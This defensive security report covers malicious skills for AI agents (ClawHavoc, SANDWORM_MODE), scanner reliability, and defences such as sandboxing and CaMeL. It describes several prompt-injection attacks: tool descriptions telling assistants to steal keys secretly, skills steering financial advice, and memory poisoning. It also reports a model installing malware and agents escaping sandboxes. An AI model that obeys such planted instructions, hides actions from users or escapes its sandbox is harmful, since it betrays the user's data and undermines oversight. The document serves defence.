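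An OpenClaw skill doesn't have its own permissions, unlike a phone app, which a user can let see photos but not contacts. When the agent runs a script from the skill, the operating system gives the script the same access as the agent. If the skill contains only text instructions, the agent carries them out itself, through accounts it is already logged in to. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity.

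A skill that needs only one spreadsheet also gets access to everything else the agent can use. It can't use an account that the agent can't access, and the agent may refuse to follow the skill's instructions.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three gives an attacker something to steal, a way to plant instructions and a way to get the data out. The Hacker News (2026) reported a warning from Palo Alto Networks that OpenClaw has all three.

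### What makes the harm worse

An agent can read an instruction, open a file and send out its contents within seconds, so a person has little time to step in. Often nobody is watching. One skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, runs every few hours without supervision and has the agent fetch new instructions whenever the site publishes them.

Malicious instructions can also manipulate the agent's judgement, which might otherwise have stopped the attack. All 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

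Some instructions do harm without any theft. Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill called money-radar, which claimed to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through links that tracked referrals. By editing the list, the publisher could at any time change the advice given by every agent that had installed the skill.

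An attack can also outlast the task that started it. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, and Palo Alto Networks warned that an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments there for the agent to combine into a harmful instruction later. The warning did not report an actual attack of this kind. An attacker's changes to an agent's settings also persist, because the agent reloads them each time it starts.

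Attackers can use stolen keys to harm other systems. The Shai-Hulud worm, for example, used programmers' npm tokens to publish infected packages. A stolen key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the victim deletes the malware from their computer.

Finally, many agents can fail together. People who install the same skill give their agents the same instructions, so an attack that works on one agent will probably work on many others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could use the site's self-updating skill to hijack all 1.5 million of its users, though they don't claim that the operator did so. The security firm AIR's altered web page, described earlier, used the same weakness.

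According to Unit 42, a skill called letssendit was built to have many agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could sell once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, others as YouTube utilities or automatic updaters, and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

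The skills looked professional but, like the fake Yahoo Finance tool, came with instructions to install another program first. On Windows, this program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also takes the keys that programmers use to log in to remote machines.

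Trend Micro studied 39 closely related skills and tested what happened when an agent read them. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. An agent running OpenAI's older GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it.

Even then, the theft required the user's cooperation. The Mac's security check rejected the program, so the user had to choose to run it anyway. A fake dialogue box then asked for the user's password, and a last prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. A careful user had several chances to stop, though Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have granted the Finder permission.

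If the user went along with all this, the malware collected the password, the Apple keychain (where Macs store passwords and certificates), Apple Notes, and documents from three common folders, then uploaded them. This version didn't set itself up to restart later, but Unit 42 found that some skills from the same period scheduled a recurring job that kept the attacker's connection open even after the user removed the skill.

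The campaign continued after it was publicized. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills from all campaigns among more than 10,700. One of the original servers was still active more than three months after the first reports. On 17 May, an account published two new skills that used the same kind of false requirement but a different stealer and a new server. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. OpenClaw deleted both after Unit 42 reported them.

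The number of malicious skills and what their malware can steal are well documented, but the damage is not. Neither Koi nor Trend Micro reports how many people ran the malware, how many wallets it emptied or how much money victims lost. Download counts wouldn't measure the damage, because many downloads would have ended at one of the prompts.

### SANDWORM_MODE

The SANDWORM_MODE worm, which appeared on npm the same month, targeted programmers. Its 19 known packages had names close to those of popular tools, including OpenClaw and Anthropic's assistant Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, they also behaved like the software they imitated, so a programmer who had mistyped a name might notice nothing wrong.

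The worm sent cryptocurrency keys to the attackers within seconds. It then waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its second stage, except on automated build machines, where it continued immediately. CrowdStrike explains that these machines may exist only briefly, so the second stage might never run if the worm waited.

In the second stage, the worm searched password managers, notes and messages. It had code to publish infected versions of the victim's packages and to add a malicious dependency to the victim's projects. It also changed a template on the computer so that every new project would start out infected.

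The worm's most unusual part targeted AI coding assistants. Many of these connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools with descriptions, which the model reads but the user may never see. The worm installed a rogue MCP server on the victim's computer and added it to the settings of any assistant it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf.

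The server offered three tools that looked like ordinary programming aids. Each tool's description told the assistant to read the user's secret keys before using the tool, pass them to it and not tell the user. Deleting the infected package would not have removed the server, because it stayed in the settings. Victims also had to replace every key the worm could have read, and check their projects, templates and assistants for changes.

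The rogue server saved the keys in a hidden folder on the victim's computer, but in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security firm Endor Labs, Raj (2026) found no code that sent that folder anywhere. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, which summarises Socket's findings, says instead that the worm later sent the keys out with the other data it stole. If Raj is right, the assistant would have gathered the keys without completing the theft, though other parts of the worm could still have stolen many of them directly.

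| What the worm could do | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Steal keys and passwords directly | Working code |
| Spread through stolen accounts | Working code, but all 19 known packages came from two publisher accounts |
| Use an AI assistant to collect keys | Working code to collect them, but accounts differ on whether it sent them out |
| Erase the user's files | Switched off in the samples that Raj examined |

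CrowdStrike describes the erasing routine without mentioning that it was off.

Socket thought the attackers were still testing some features but were distributing the worm on purpose. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication, and npm later removed them. In July, five months after the discovery, CrowdStrike still counted 19 packages from two accounts. If the worm had spread widely, it should have left infected packages under its victims' names, so it probably did not spread far on npm. It could still have infected private projects, which that count would not include.

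The earlier Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through stolen accounts, already hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. There is working code for the newer step, turning an assistant against its user, but little evidence that it has caused damage.

Such a worm is hard to catch after installation because its activity looks much like the normal work of coding assistants and build machines, which also run commands, change settings and publish packages. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers.

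### What a miss costs on average

Suppose a team installs 500 skills a year and 0.16% of them are malicious, the lower of the two base rates discussed earlier. If nothing blocks them, the team installs 0.8 malicious skills a year. A scanner with a 5% miss rate lets through 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years on average. At a 90% miss rate, which is realistic against attackers who have tested their skills first, the scanner lets one through about every 17 months.

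One miss per team every 25 years adds up to about 400 incidents a year among 10,000 such teams. The incidents would cluster, because a scanner tends to catch or miss most of a campaign like ClawHavoc at once. The teams might have few incidents one year and thousands the next.

The average cost to one team is

expected yearly loss = skills installed × base rate × miss rate × loss per miss.

Suppose each miss costs the team $1 million. A 5% miss rate then costs it $40,000 a year on average. The table compares two improvements. One lowers the miss rate from 5% to 1%. The other keeps the same scanner but limits what missed code can reach, so that each miss costs $10,000 instead of $1 million.

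| Miss rate | Loss per miss: $1 million | Loss per miss: $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40,000 a year | $400 a year |
| 1% | $8,000 a year | $80 a year |
| 90% | $720,000 a year | $7,200 a year |

A hundredfold cut helps more than a fivefold one, but only if the team can achieve it. That may be realistic when access is easy to divide. An agent that can open one client's files instead of a hundred clients' exposes about a hundredth as much. But if the agent needs a single key that opens the whole company, the team can't cut its reach this way without changing how the company manages keys.

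Catching more malware often means more false alarms, and attackers can undo the gain. If they raise the miss rate from 1% to 90%, the expected annual loss rises from $8,000 to $720,000 for the team with broad access, but only to $7,200 for the team with limited access.

The average loss of $40,000 a year also hides what matters most to a small team. In most years the team loses nothing, but in about one year in 25 it loses $1 million, which could close the business. A hundredfold cut in either the miss rate or reach would lower the average to $400, but if only the miss rate were cut, the rare loss would still be $1 million.

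The base rate could be far too low for some teams. Koi's first audit found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. A team that picked 500 ClawHub skills at random would have chosen about 60 malicious ones, and a scanner with a 5% miss rate would have let through about three. Few people pick skills at random, and a team that sticks to well-known ones would probably choose far fewer malicious ones.

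### When is one miss catastrophic?

None of this makes every miss a disaster. A miss is ruinous only if four things are true:

1. The malicious code runs, or the agent follows the malicious instructions.
2. It has the access it needs to do serious harm.
3. Nobody stops it in time.
4. It does something that nobody can undo.

ClawHavoc could fail at the first condition, when the agent refused to install the program or the user heeded the Mac's warning. SANDWORM_MODE tried to get around the third condition by stealing cryptocurrency keys first. Someone who discovered the attack a day later could still replace a publishing key before anyone misused it, but could not reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

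If each of the four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, only one miss in 16 would be ruinous, and the 400 yearly incidents would include 25 disasters. The 50% is invented, and the conditions are not really independent. People who want an agent to do a lot without asking often give it broad access and also leave it unattended, so a miss is more likely to meet several conditions at once than this calculation assumes.

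The deployment therefore matters a great deal:

| Deployment | Does it meet the four conditions? |
|---|---|
| Personal agent on the owner's main computer, working unattended, with access to mail and a cryptocurrency wallet | Yes. It can send away the owner's savings before anyone looks. |
| Build machine that can publish a popular package | Yes. Other people may install the malicious version within minutes. |
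| Coding assistant that asks before each command | Sometimes. A programmer who approves everything provides little protection. |
| Company agent with keys that expire quickly and files that have backups | Usually not, unless it can read confidential data. |
| Agent in a closed test environment, with copied data and no real keys | No. Someone can delete the environment and start again. |

Backups can restore files that malware deletes, but they can't undo the theft of a customer database or a medical record. Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them, but that may still be enough for a worm that publishes an infected package within seconds.

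Whether a loss is ruinous also depends on who bears it. The theft of a wallet with $20,000 in it could take one person's entire savings but would barely affect a large company. A skill that takes $20 from each of a million users ruins none of them, yet the attacker gains $20 million.

A closed environment protects only what is outside it. A malicious skill with an outside connection can still steal a real password that the user puts inside. The environment also doesn't protect users from acting on what the agent tells them. Even if an agent running money-radar couldn't read any private files, it could still lead its user to transfer their savings into a bad investment.

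## What is a scanner still worth, and what should stand behind it?

Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage from malware that a scanner misses, but malware that a scanner stops before it runs does no damage. Scanning also requires little from the user, whereas every restriction on an agent prevents it from doing something it otherwise could.

### The case for scanning

Scanners are very good at stopping malware that attacks everyone. In August 2012, a team collected 922 malware samples using honeypots, decoy computers that appear vulnerable to attract attacks. The team sent the samples to 42 antivirus engines through VirusTotal every day. The three best engines each missed about one check in 20,000, and 35 of the 42 missed less than 1.3% of checks, according to *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013) by Cukier, Gashi and colleagues. G DATA says the engines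 on VirusTotal have only a fraction of the abilities of full antivirus products, so the full products may do better still.

These are old results for Windows malware that mostly spread by itself, which is the easiest kind to collect. But there is similar evidence for skills. Among the publicly reported skills in *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal caught nearly all of those that installed other malware, though it missed most of those that stole credentials. Still, a marketplace without VirusTotal would have to deal with mass-produced malicious skills as well.

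Scanning can also waste little of reviewers' time on false alarms, even where malware is rare. *One Detector Fits All* describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI, with a detector tuned to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. Each day, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. More than half of its alarms were real, although the malicious packages it found made up only about 0.1% of the total. Such a low false-positive rate makes the base-rate problem much less severe. The number of malicious packages the detector missed is unknown, because nobody reviewed the tens of thousands it passed.

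The evidence that scanning makes attackers spend effort is less direct. Most npm malware uses no evasion technique, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning. Criminals who attacked Windows users, by contrast, tested their malware with services like AVCheck. But the effort can be small, as Trail of Bits found, and an attacker can spread it over hundreds of uploads. Scanning probably deters a professional with a valuable target much less than it deters people who copy attacks they don't understand.

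Third, one discovery can protect many people. VirusTotal shares the samples it receives with antivirus vendors, so a file that one person submits can improve everyone's scanner. When a registry removes a malicious package, it protects even users who have no scanner. *One Detector Fits All* reported 346 malicious packages to the Python community.

Somebody still has to discover that a file is malicious. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of more than 3.2 million files, includes a set of malware that no antivirus product detected at first. Anyone who received one of those files early got no help from other people's experience with it.

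### Does a second scanner help?

If two scanners each miss 10% of malware and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they fail on the same samples, both miss 10%, and the second scanner adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere between. For two scanners with the same miss rate *m*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss, if each misses 10% |
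|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

One pair of npm tools made almost independent errors. In Guo and colleagues' collection, GuardDog found nothing in 10.08% of the malicious packages and OSSGadget found nothing in 8.44%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 0.85% of the packages, and they actually missed 1.06%. That figure is probably too low, because the experts who labelled the collection used these same two tools to find suspicious code, so they were more likely to discard a malicious package as harmless if neither tool found anything in it.

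Antivirus engines also complement one another. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) sent 1,599 samples from 2008 to 32 engines, each sample daily for up to 30 days. They excluded the six worst engines so that weak products would not inflate the benefit of combining engines. None of the remaining 26 detected every sample every time, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did just over half of the possible groups of three. Combining engines also shortened the wait for new signatures, since a user with several engines waits only for the fastest vendor.

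The engines' failures were correlated, however. At least once, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same sample on the same day. Every engine had a miss rate below 10%, so this would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Matching verdicts from several engines may also amount to only one independent opinion. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites a study that found a cluster of six VirusTotal engines with nearly identical verdicts on 98% of files. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found groups of highly correlated scanners for web addresses and considered whether some copy others. It notes that similar verdicts can also mean that several independent methods have correctly found the same threat.

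The undetected files in *EMBER2024* are an extreme example. VirusTotal runs about 70 engines. If each independently missed half of all new malware, the chance of all 70 missing a given file would be less than one in a billion trillion. Such files exist because new malware can lack whatever most engines look for.

LLM judges share errors too, at least on one other task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges,

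equivalent number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

so these three were worth about 1.4. This number measures how much information the votes contain, and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Choosing the better answer is also a different task from finding malware, so the 0.56 may not carry over. But it is a good reason not to assume that judges from three companies will catch one another's mistakes.

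The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one were much less correlated, at 0.07. A marketplace would probably gain more from combining different kinds of scanner than from adding another LLM judge. Guo and colleagues found that 21% of npm malware lies outside the code that code-analysis tools examine, for example in a package's configuration file, so a second code-analysis tool would miss it too.

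### Disagreement among skill scanners

Skill scanners give different results. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and NVIDIA's skillspector on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but for 81.9% of those, only one did. All three flagged 468. *After the Party* (2026) found a similar pattern in 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, and all three flagged 446. Agreement was also low among the five scanners that *Context Matters* (2026) compared on 27,111 skills from skills.sh.

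Many of these disagreements may be false alarms, so they don't prove that the scanners cover one another's gaps.

Koc and colleagues' figures let us check this for the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them. The other two scanners flagged only six more, but they also flagged more than 30,000 skills that VirusTotal had not. None of the three flagged the remaining 50, which ClawHub judged malicious from other evidence, such as where they came from.

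The comparison is somewhat unfair to skillspector, which warns about risky behaviour and isn't meant to label a skill malicious. ClawHub's verdicts also come from a language model that was given the scanners' results, so they are not an independent check. Even so, blocking every skill with at least one flag would have removed more than half the marketplace and left about a quarter of these malicious skills in place.

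How to combine the verdicts is a problem in itself. Suppose each of two independent scanners misses 10% of malware and flags 5% of harmless code:

| Rule | Malware missed | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one scanner | 10% | 5% |
| Block if either flags | 1% | 9.75% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 0.25% |

G DATA describes antivirus products as stacks of layers, in which a layer that catches only 20% of malware is worth having if the others would miss some of what it catches. But when one layer raises a false alarm, the whole product usually does too. The company thinks the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.001%. At 5%, a scanner would flag 25,000 of the roughly 500,000 files in a Windows system folder.

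In Guo and colleagues' test, the best single tool had an F1 of 95.98% and the best combination reached 97.02%, a small but useful gain. But pairing a good tool with one that flagged too much harmless code lowered the result.

None of these figures accounts for an attacker who tests code against every scanner in the stack. Adding scanners makes evasion harder, since a single version of the code has to get past all of them. But the attacker will look for a weakness they share, as Trail of Bits did with the skill that presented a hostile package source as company policy. Cisco's scanner and all three services used by skills.sh let it through.

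### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox runs a program behind a barrier and checks each request it makes to the rest of the computer. The operating system might let a skill read one folder, write to another and start no other programs. Least privilege decides what those limits should be. The checks are the same for harmless and malicious code, so a new disguise gains the attacker nothing. (This is the advantage of watching a program run over predicting what it will do, and it has the theoretical limits described earlier.)

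ClawHavoc offers some evidence that such limits matter, because the Mac's security prompts gave users several chances to stop the theft. But the limits do little against an attacker who can persuade the user to grant every permission, so they work best when a cautious administrator sets them in advance.

The main drawback of strict limits is that they make an agent less useful. An agent that can read only one folder can't find a missing file in another, and a user who is asked to approve every command soon does so without reading. It is also hard to know in advance what access a task will need. In Koc and colleagues' collection, skillspector flagged 9,641 skills for excessive access, and ClawHub rated nearly half of those clean. Strict limits would break some of these skills or force their makers to redesign them.

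Restrictions can also lead honest developers to work around them. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that changes how an office program loads code, because some sandboxes block a connection the program needs. Trail of Bits could hardly imagine a more suspicious thing for a skill to do, though it thought the purpose was probably legitimate. It also warned that an attacker who could plant a file in the right place might use the script to run malicious code.

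A sandbox is software, so it can have flaws or be carelessly configured. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its own agents had escaped from their sandboxes. A sandbox also can't protect what someone has deliberately put inside it. If an agent needs the customer database to do its work, malicious code in the same sandbox can read the database too.

### Keys that expire

A short-lived credential is a key that stops working after minutes or hours. The agent proves its identity to a separate service, which issues a key for one task. A one-hour key stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, compared with six months for a one-year key.

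Short-lived keys help more against slow attacks than fast ones. The second stage of SANDWORM_MODE usually waited at least two days, so a one-hour key stolen at the start would have expired by then. But expiry does little against a worm that acts within seconds. Malware that stays on the computer can also steal each new key as it arrives.

Attackers can target the service that issues the keys or the system that uses them. In the TanStack case, they took over the automated publishing system, which could obtain valid keys whenever it needed to publish a package.

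Short-lived keys also make operations more fragile. If the service that issues them fails, agents and build machines stop working, and engineers under pressure may create a permanent key as a backup. A thief who finds that key gets all the access that short-lived keys were supposed to prevent.

A key's permissions usually matter as much as its lifetime. A key that lasts a year but can only read one repository may be safer than one that lasts ten minutes but can delete every server.

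### Limits on where data can go

Malicious code that steals a secret has to send it somewhere. An administrator can put a filter between the agent and the internet that allows connections only to listed addresses. The spreadsheet skill could then read the user's file but couldn't upload it to the attacker's server. The filter would also have blocked the hostile package source in Trail of Bits' skill, no matter how convincing the explanation was, because the address would not have been on the list.

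A network filter's weak point is any approved service that strangers can also use. A coding agent usually needs GitHub and npm. The Shai-Hulud worm put stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories and spread by publishing packages to npm. A filter that approved both services and checked only the destination would have allowed this traffic. A stricter filter could allow downloads from npm but block uploads, though it would have to inspect the requests themselves.

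The list also takes work to maintain. A research agent that can open only 20 websites isn't very useful, and an administrator who approves every request for a new address will eventually approve a bad one. Network limits therefore work best for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job. They don't prevent damage that needs no connection, such as deleting files.

### Allowlists and curated marketplaces

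Unlike a scanner, an allowlist blocks everything that nobody has approved, so it blocks new malware by default, even if no scanner could recognise it.

Trail of Bits strongly discourages using public skill marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. It recommends that companies keep their own curated collections, pin each dependency to an exact version, and control who can add or update dependencies. Trail of Bits publishes such a collection itself, so it isn't neutral, but the advice is standard practice for ordinary software.

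Scanning can also be stricter when the list of packages is short, because even a high false alarm rate then produces few alarms. *One Detector Fits All* included a second trial, on 1,596 packages used by a large multinational company. The detector was set to flag 10% of harmless releases, a hundred times the rate in the PyPI trial, and it raised 1.24 false alarms a day. At the same setting, the PyPI trial would have produced about 250 a day.

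Curation depends on people repeatedly making good decisions, and even a sound decision can go out of date. The curators who accepted AIR's test skill had approved harmless files. Pinning the skill's version would not have helped, because only the linked web page changed.

Trusting the author isn't enough. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it claimed, but it also accepted commands in ways its description didn't properly disclose, without clear access control. ClawHub marked it suspicious. The author apparently meant no harm, but an outsider might have been able to use those commands.

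G DATA warns that if an administrator allowlists everything with a certain certificate or behaviour, malware that acquires the certificate or imitates the behaviour gets in too. Approving only one exact version avoids this, but then somebody has to approve every update. Users who wait a month for a tool they need may install it somewhere the company can't see.

### Fewer kinds of file

A marketplace can also refuse files that its scanners can't read well. ClawHub accepts only certain file types and rejects compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits found that this restriction greatly reduced its options for attack without meaningfully limiting what skills could do. It had far more options on skills.sh, which accepted any collection of files.

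This seems to be a small burden for most skills. Only about 10% of those in Koc and colleagues' collection included any code files, and many of those files were presumably ordinary scripts that a reviewer can read. A developer whose skill needs a compiled tool would have to distribute the tool separately, which moves the risk without removing it. The attacker behind the fake Yahoo Finance skill deliberately used separate distribution.

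File restrictions also can't stop harmful instructions in plain text. Using only permitted files, Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's checks on its first attempt by exploiting a limit on how much text a scanner read. A cap on file length would address that trick, but there is no comparable restriction for a short, clearly written malicious instruction.

### Signatures and reproducible builds

A digital signature lets a user check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker alters the file on a download server, the check fails. In June 2026, Koc and colleagues described signing on ClawHub as still a proposal.

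A signature proves where a file came from but not its purpose. A dishonest publisher, or an attacker with the publisher's key, can sign malware. Provenance records also show how the file was built. They could have exposed the malicious axios release, but not the malicious TanStack packages, whose provenance was valid.

With reproducible builds, several people compile the same source code independently and check that they get identical files. If one file differs, something other than the source has affected it. This check could have caught the Trail of Bits skill whose compiled file did more than the readable script beside it. Comparing xz with its public source could have exposed the extra build step.

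Identical results are hard to get because compilers often insert dates, folder names or other details of the machine, and developers have to remove every source of variation. The method also can't detect harmful code in the source itself, since every honest builder will reproduce it exactly. Nor can it detect a corrupted compiler that all the builders use, as in Thompson's example, because their results will still match.

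These checks are worth having because they narrow down how an attack could have happened and which copies to distrust. But passing them would be a poor reason to give a package access to a company's secrets.

### Separating instructions from data

Many attacks on agents work because a language model receives the user's request and an attacker's text in the same stream. The model can treat an email that says "forward this file" as a request from its user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps the user's request separate from such text by using an ordinary program to control what its language models can do.

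Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet and email the summary to Maria. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with the steps: open the spreadsheet, summarise it, look up Maria's address and send the email.
2. A second model reads the spreadsheet and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if a cell tells it to.
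3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those records against security rules. It can refuse to send the email if the address came from an untrusted cell and not from the user's contacts.

A malicious cell can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the cell. CaMeL doesn't have to recognise the cell as malicious. An attacker who keeps rewording the cell gains little, because wording alone can't make CaMeL's interpreter skip a rule.

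On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, a moderate drop from the 84% that an undefended system completed. The drop could be larger when the agent can't plan before reading the data, such as when it has to follow up on whatever a customer's letter asks for.

Someone also has to write CaMeL's security rules. If they are too strict, CaMeL keeps asking the user for permission, and a tired user may approve a harmful action. The guarantees cover actions and data flows but not whether the agent's reports are true, so a false figure in the spreadsheet can still end up in the summary.

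FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), allows more flexible planning. It labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is, and hides untrusted text from the planning model unless the model needs it. If the model does read such text, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and can block risky actions that depend on them. The agent can adjust its plan as it learns more, but it may lose some abilities as it does so.

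Neither design solves the problem of malicious skills by itself. A skill is a set of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. If the system trusts those instructions, a malicious skill can write the plan. If the system treats them as untrusted data, the agent can't learn a new procedure from them, which was the reason for installing the skill. A compromise is to let a skill suggest steps while the rules still limit where the user's data can go. If the spreadsheet skill then proposed its upload, the interpreter would refuse it. A script in the skill's folder would also need a sandbox, because the interpreter doesn't control what a program does once it is running.

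### Waiting before installing

A team can also refuse to install a new version of a package until it has been public for a set time, often a few days. pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, added a setting for this in 2025. The team doesn't have to judge the code. The delay gives scanners, researchers and other users time to find an attack, and gives the registry time to remove it.

Several of the attacks described earlier show how much depends on the speed of discovery:

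| Attack | How long it lasted | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework on PyPI | 31 minutes, then about 8 more | Yes |
| axios on npm | About three hours | Yes |
| xz | About five weeks | No |
| function-flag on npm | More than two years | No |

Waiting a week before installing a new release tends to work best against hijacked versions of popular packages, because many people watch them and the older version is usually safe. It helps less with an obscure package that has been malicious from the start, since the package may go unexamined that week.

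If everyone waited seven days to install new releases, scanners could still catch some attacks during the wait. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency in the axios attack within minutes, and it would have done so even if nobody had installed it. But other attacks, such as the one on xz, come to light only when someone runs the code and notices something odd, and a universal wait would delay those discoveries by a week. Waiting therefore works best when scanners check new releases immediately and some people run them early, preferably in test environments with nothing to steal.

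Attackers can adapt by making the payload wait longer than users usually delay installation. Early users then won't notice the harm in time to warn others, though a scanner or researcher could still find the dormant code. Delaying installation also doesn't help with a skill that fetches new instructions from a web page, because even an old skill can fetch a page that has just changed.

The delay also postpones urgent security fixes. A team can make exceptions for them, but an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix, so someone has to check that the vulnerability is real before skipping the wait.

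### The same scanner and two agents

A software company might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its online shop. The agent installs a package containing code to steal keys and damage systems, which the scanner has missed. The agent might hold production keys, which give access to the live shop and its customer database. Or it might work in a sandbox on a copy of the code, with invented customer data. In the sandbox, it can reach only npm, for downloads, and the company's code host. Its one key expires after an hour and only lets it propose changes to a single repository. An engineer must approve those changes before a separate system puts them into production.

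| What the package tries | Agent with production keys | Agent without them |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | It gets keys to the database and servers. | It gets a short-lived key to one repository. |
| Send data to the attacker | It can upload the customer database. | It can't reach the attacker's server, but might misuse the code host. |
| Destroy data | It can delete live records, and perhaps the backups. | It can delete a test copy. |
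| Change the live shop | It can do so immediately. | It has to hide a change in a proposal and get an engineer to approve it. |

The scanner made the same mistake in both cases. In the first, the company may have to tell its customers that a thief has their data. In the second, it probably has to delete the sandbox, cancel one key and check recent proposals.

The last row is the most dangerous for the second company. If the engineer approves a malicious change without reading it carefully, the attacker's code reaches production. If the infected package is part of the shop itself, it will also run in production once the new version goes live. The production system needs its own limits because the agent's sandbox can't protect a different computer.

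The second agent is also less useful, because it can't look at live records or restart a server when the shop fails at night. With an engineer's approval, the company could give it a read-only key for one incident. This would restore some of its usefulness but expose some customer data during that time.

Suppose the restrictions give an engineer 20 extra tasks a week at 15 minutes each. Those five hours a week cost about $26,000 a year at $100 an hour. On the invented figures used earlier, restricting access reduces expected losses by about $39,600 a year if the scanner misses 5% of malicious code, but only about $7,900 if it misses 1%. A company that trusted the 1% figure would expect to lose money by restricting the agent, though it might still do so to avoid a loss it couldn't survive. If attackers had tested their code against the scanner first and the miss rate were 90%, the same restrictions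 would reduce expected losses by about $713,000 a year.
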